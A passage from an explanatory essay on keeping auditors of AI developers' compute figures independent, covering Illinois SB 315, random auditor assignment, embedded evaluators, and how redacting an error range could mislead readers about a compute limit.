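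Illinois adopts only part of this. Under the Senate version of SB 315, the developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may fear that an unfavourable finding would lose them next year's contract.

If a regulator assigned auditors at random, companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better safety tests. That loss would matter less for compute figures, since two auditors who apply the same counting rule to the same logs should get nearly the same total. A regulator could also have a second auditor repeat a few audits each year, which would expose a lenient auditor much sooner than a financial crisis exposed the rating agencies. But neither measure would help if the developer had falsified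 the logs, because even a completely independent auditor would reach the wrong conclusion.

Auditors can also lose their independence for reasons other than money. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and help verify a slowdown. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and a place at Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. But Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that a million files are as useless to them as none. An auditor of compute would need engineers to explain the scheduler logs. Rotating the auditors might be a reasonable compromise.

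Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. In a compute audit, a company could reasonably keep the token count and the model's design secret. But if it also removed the error range from the first finding above, readers would see only the auditor's signed figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and most would conclude that the model was below the limit.
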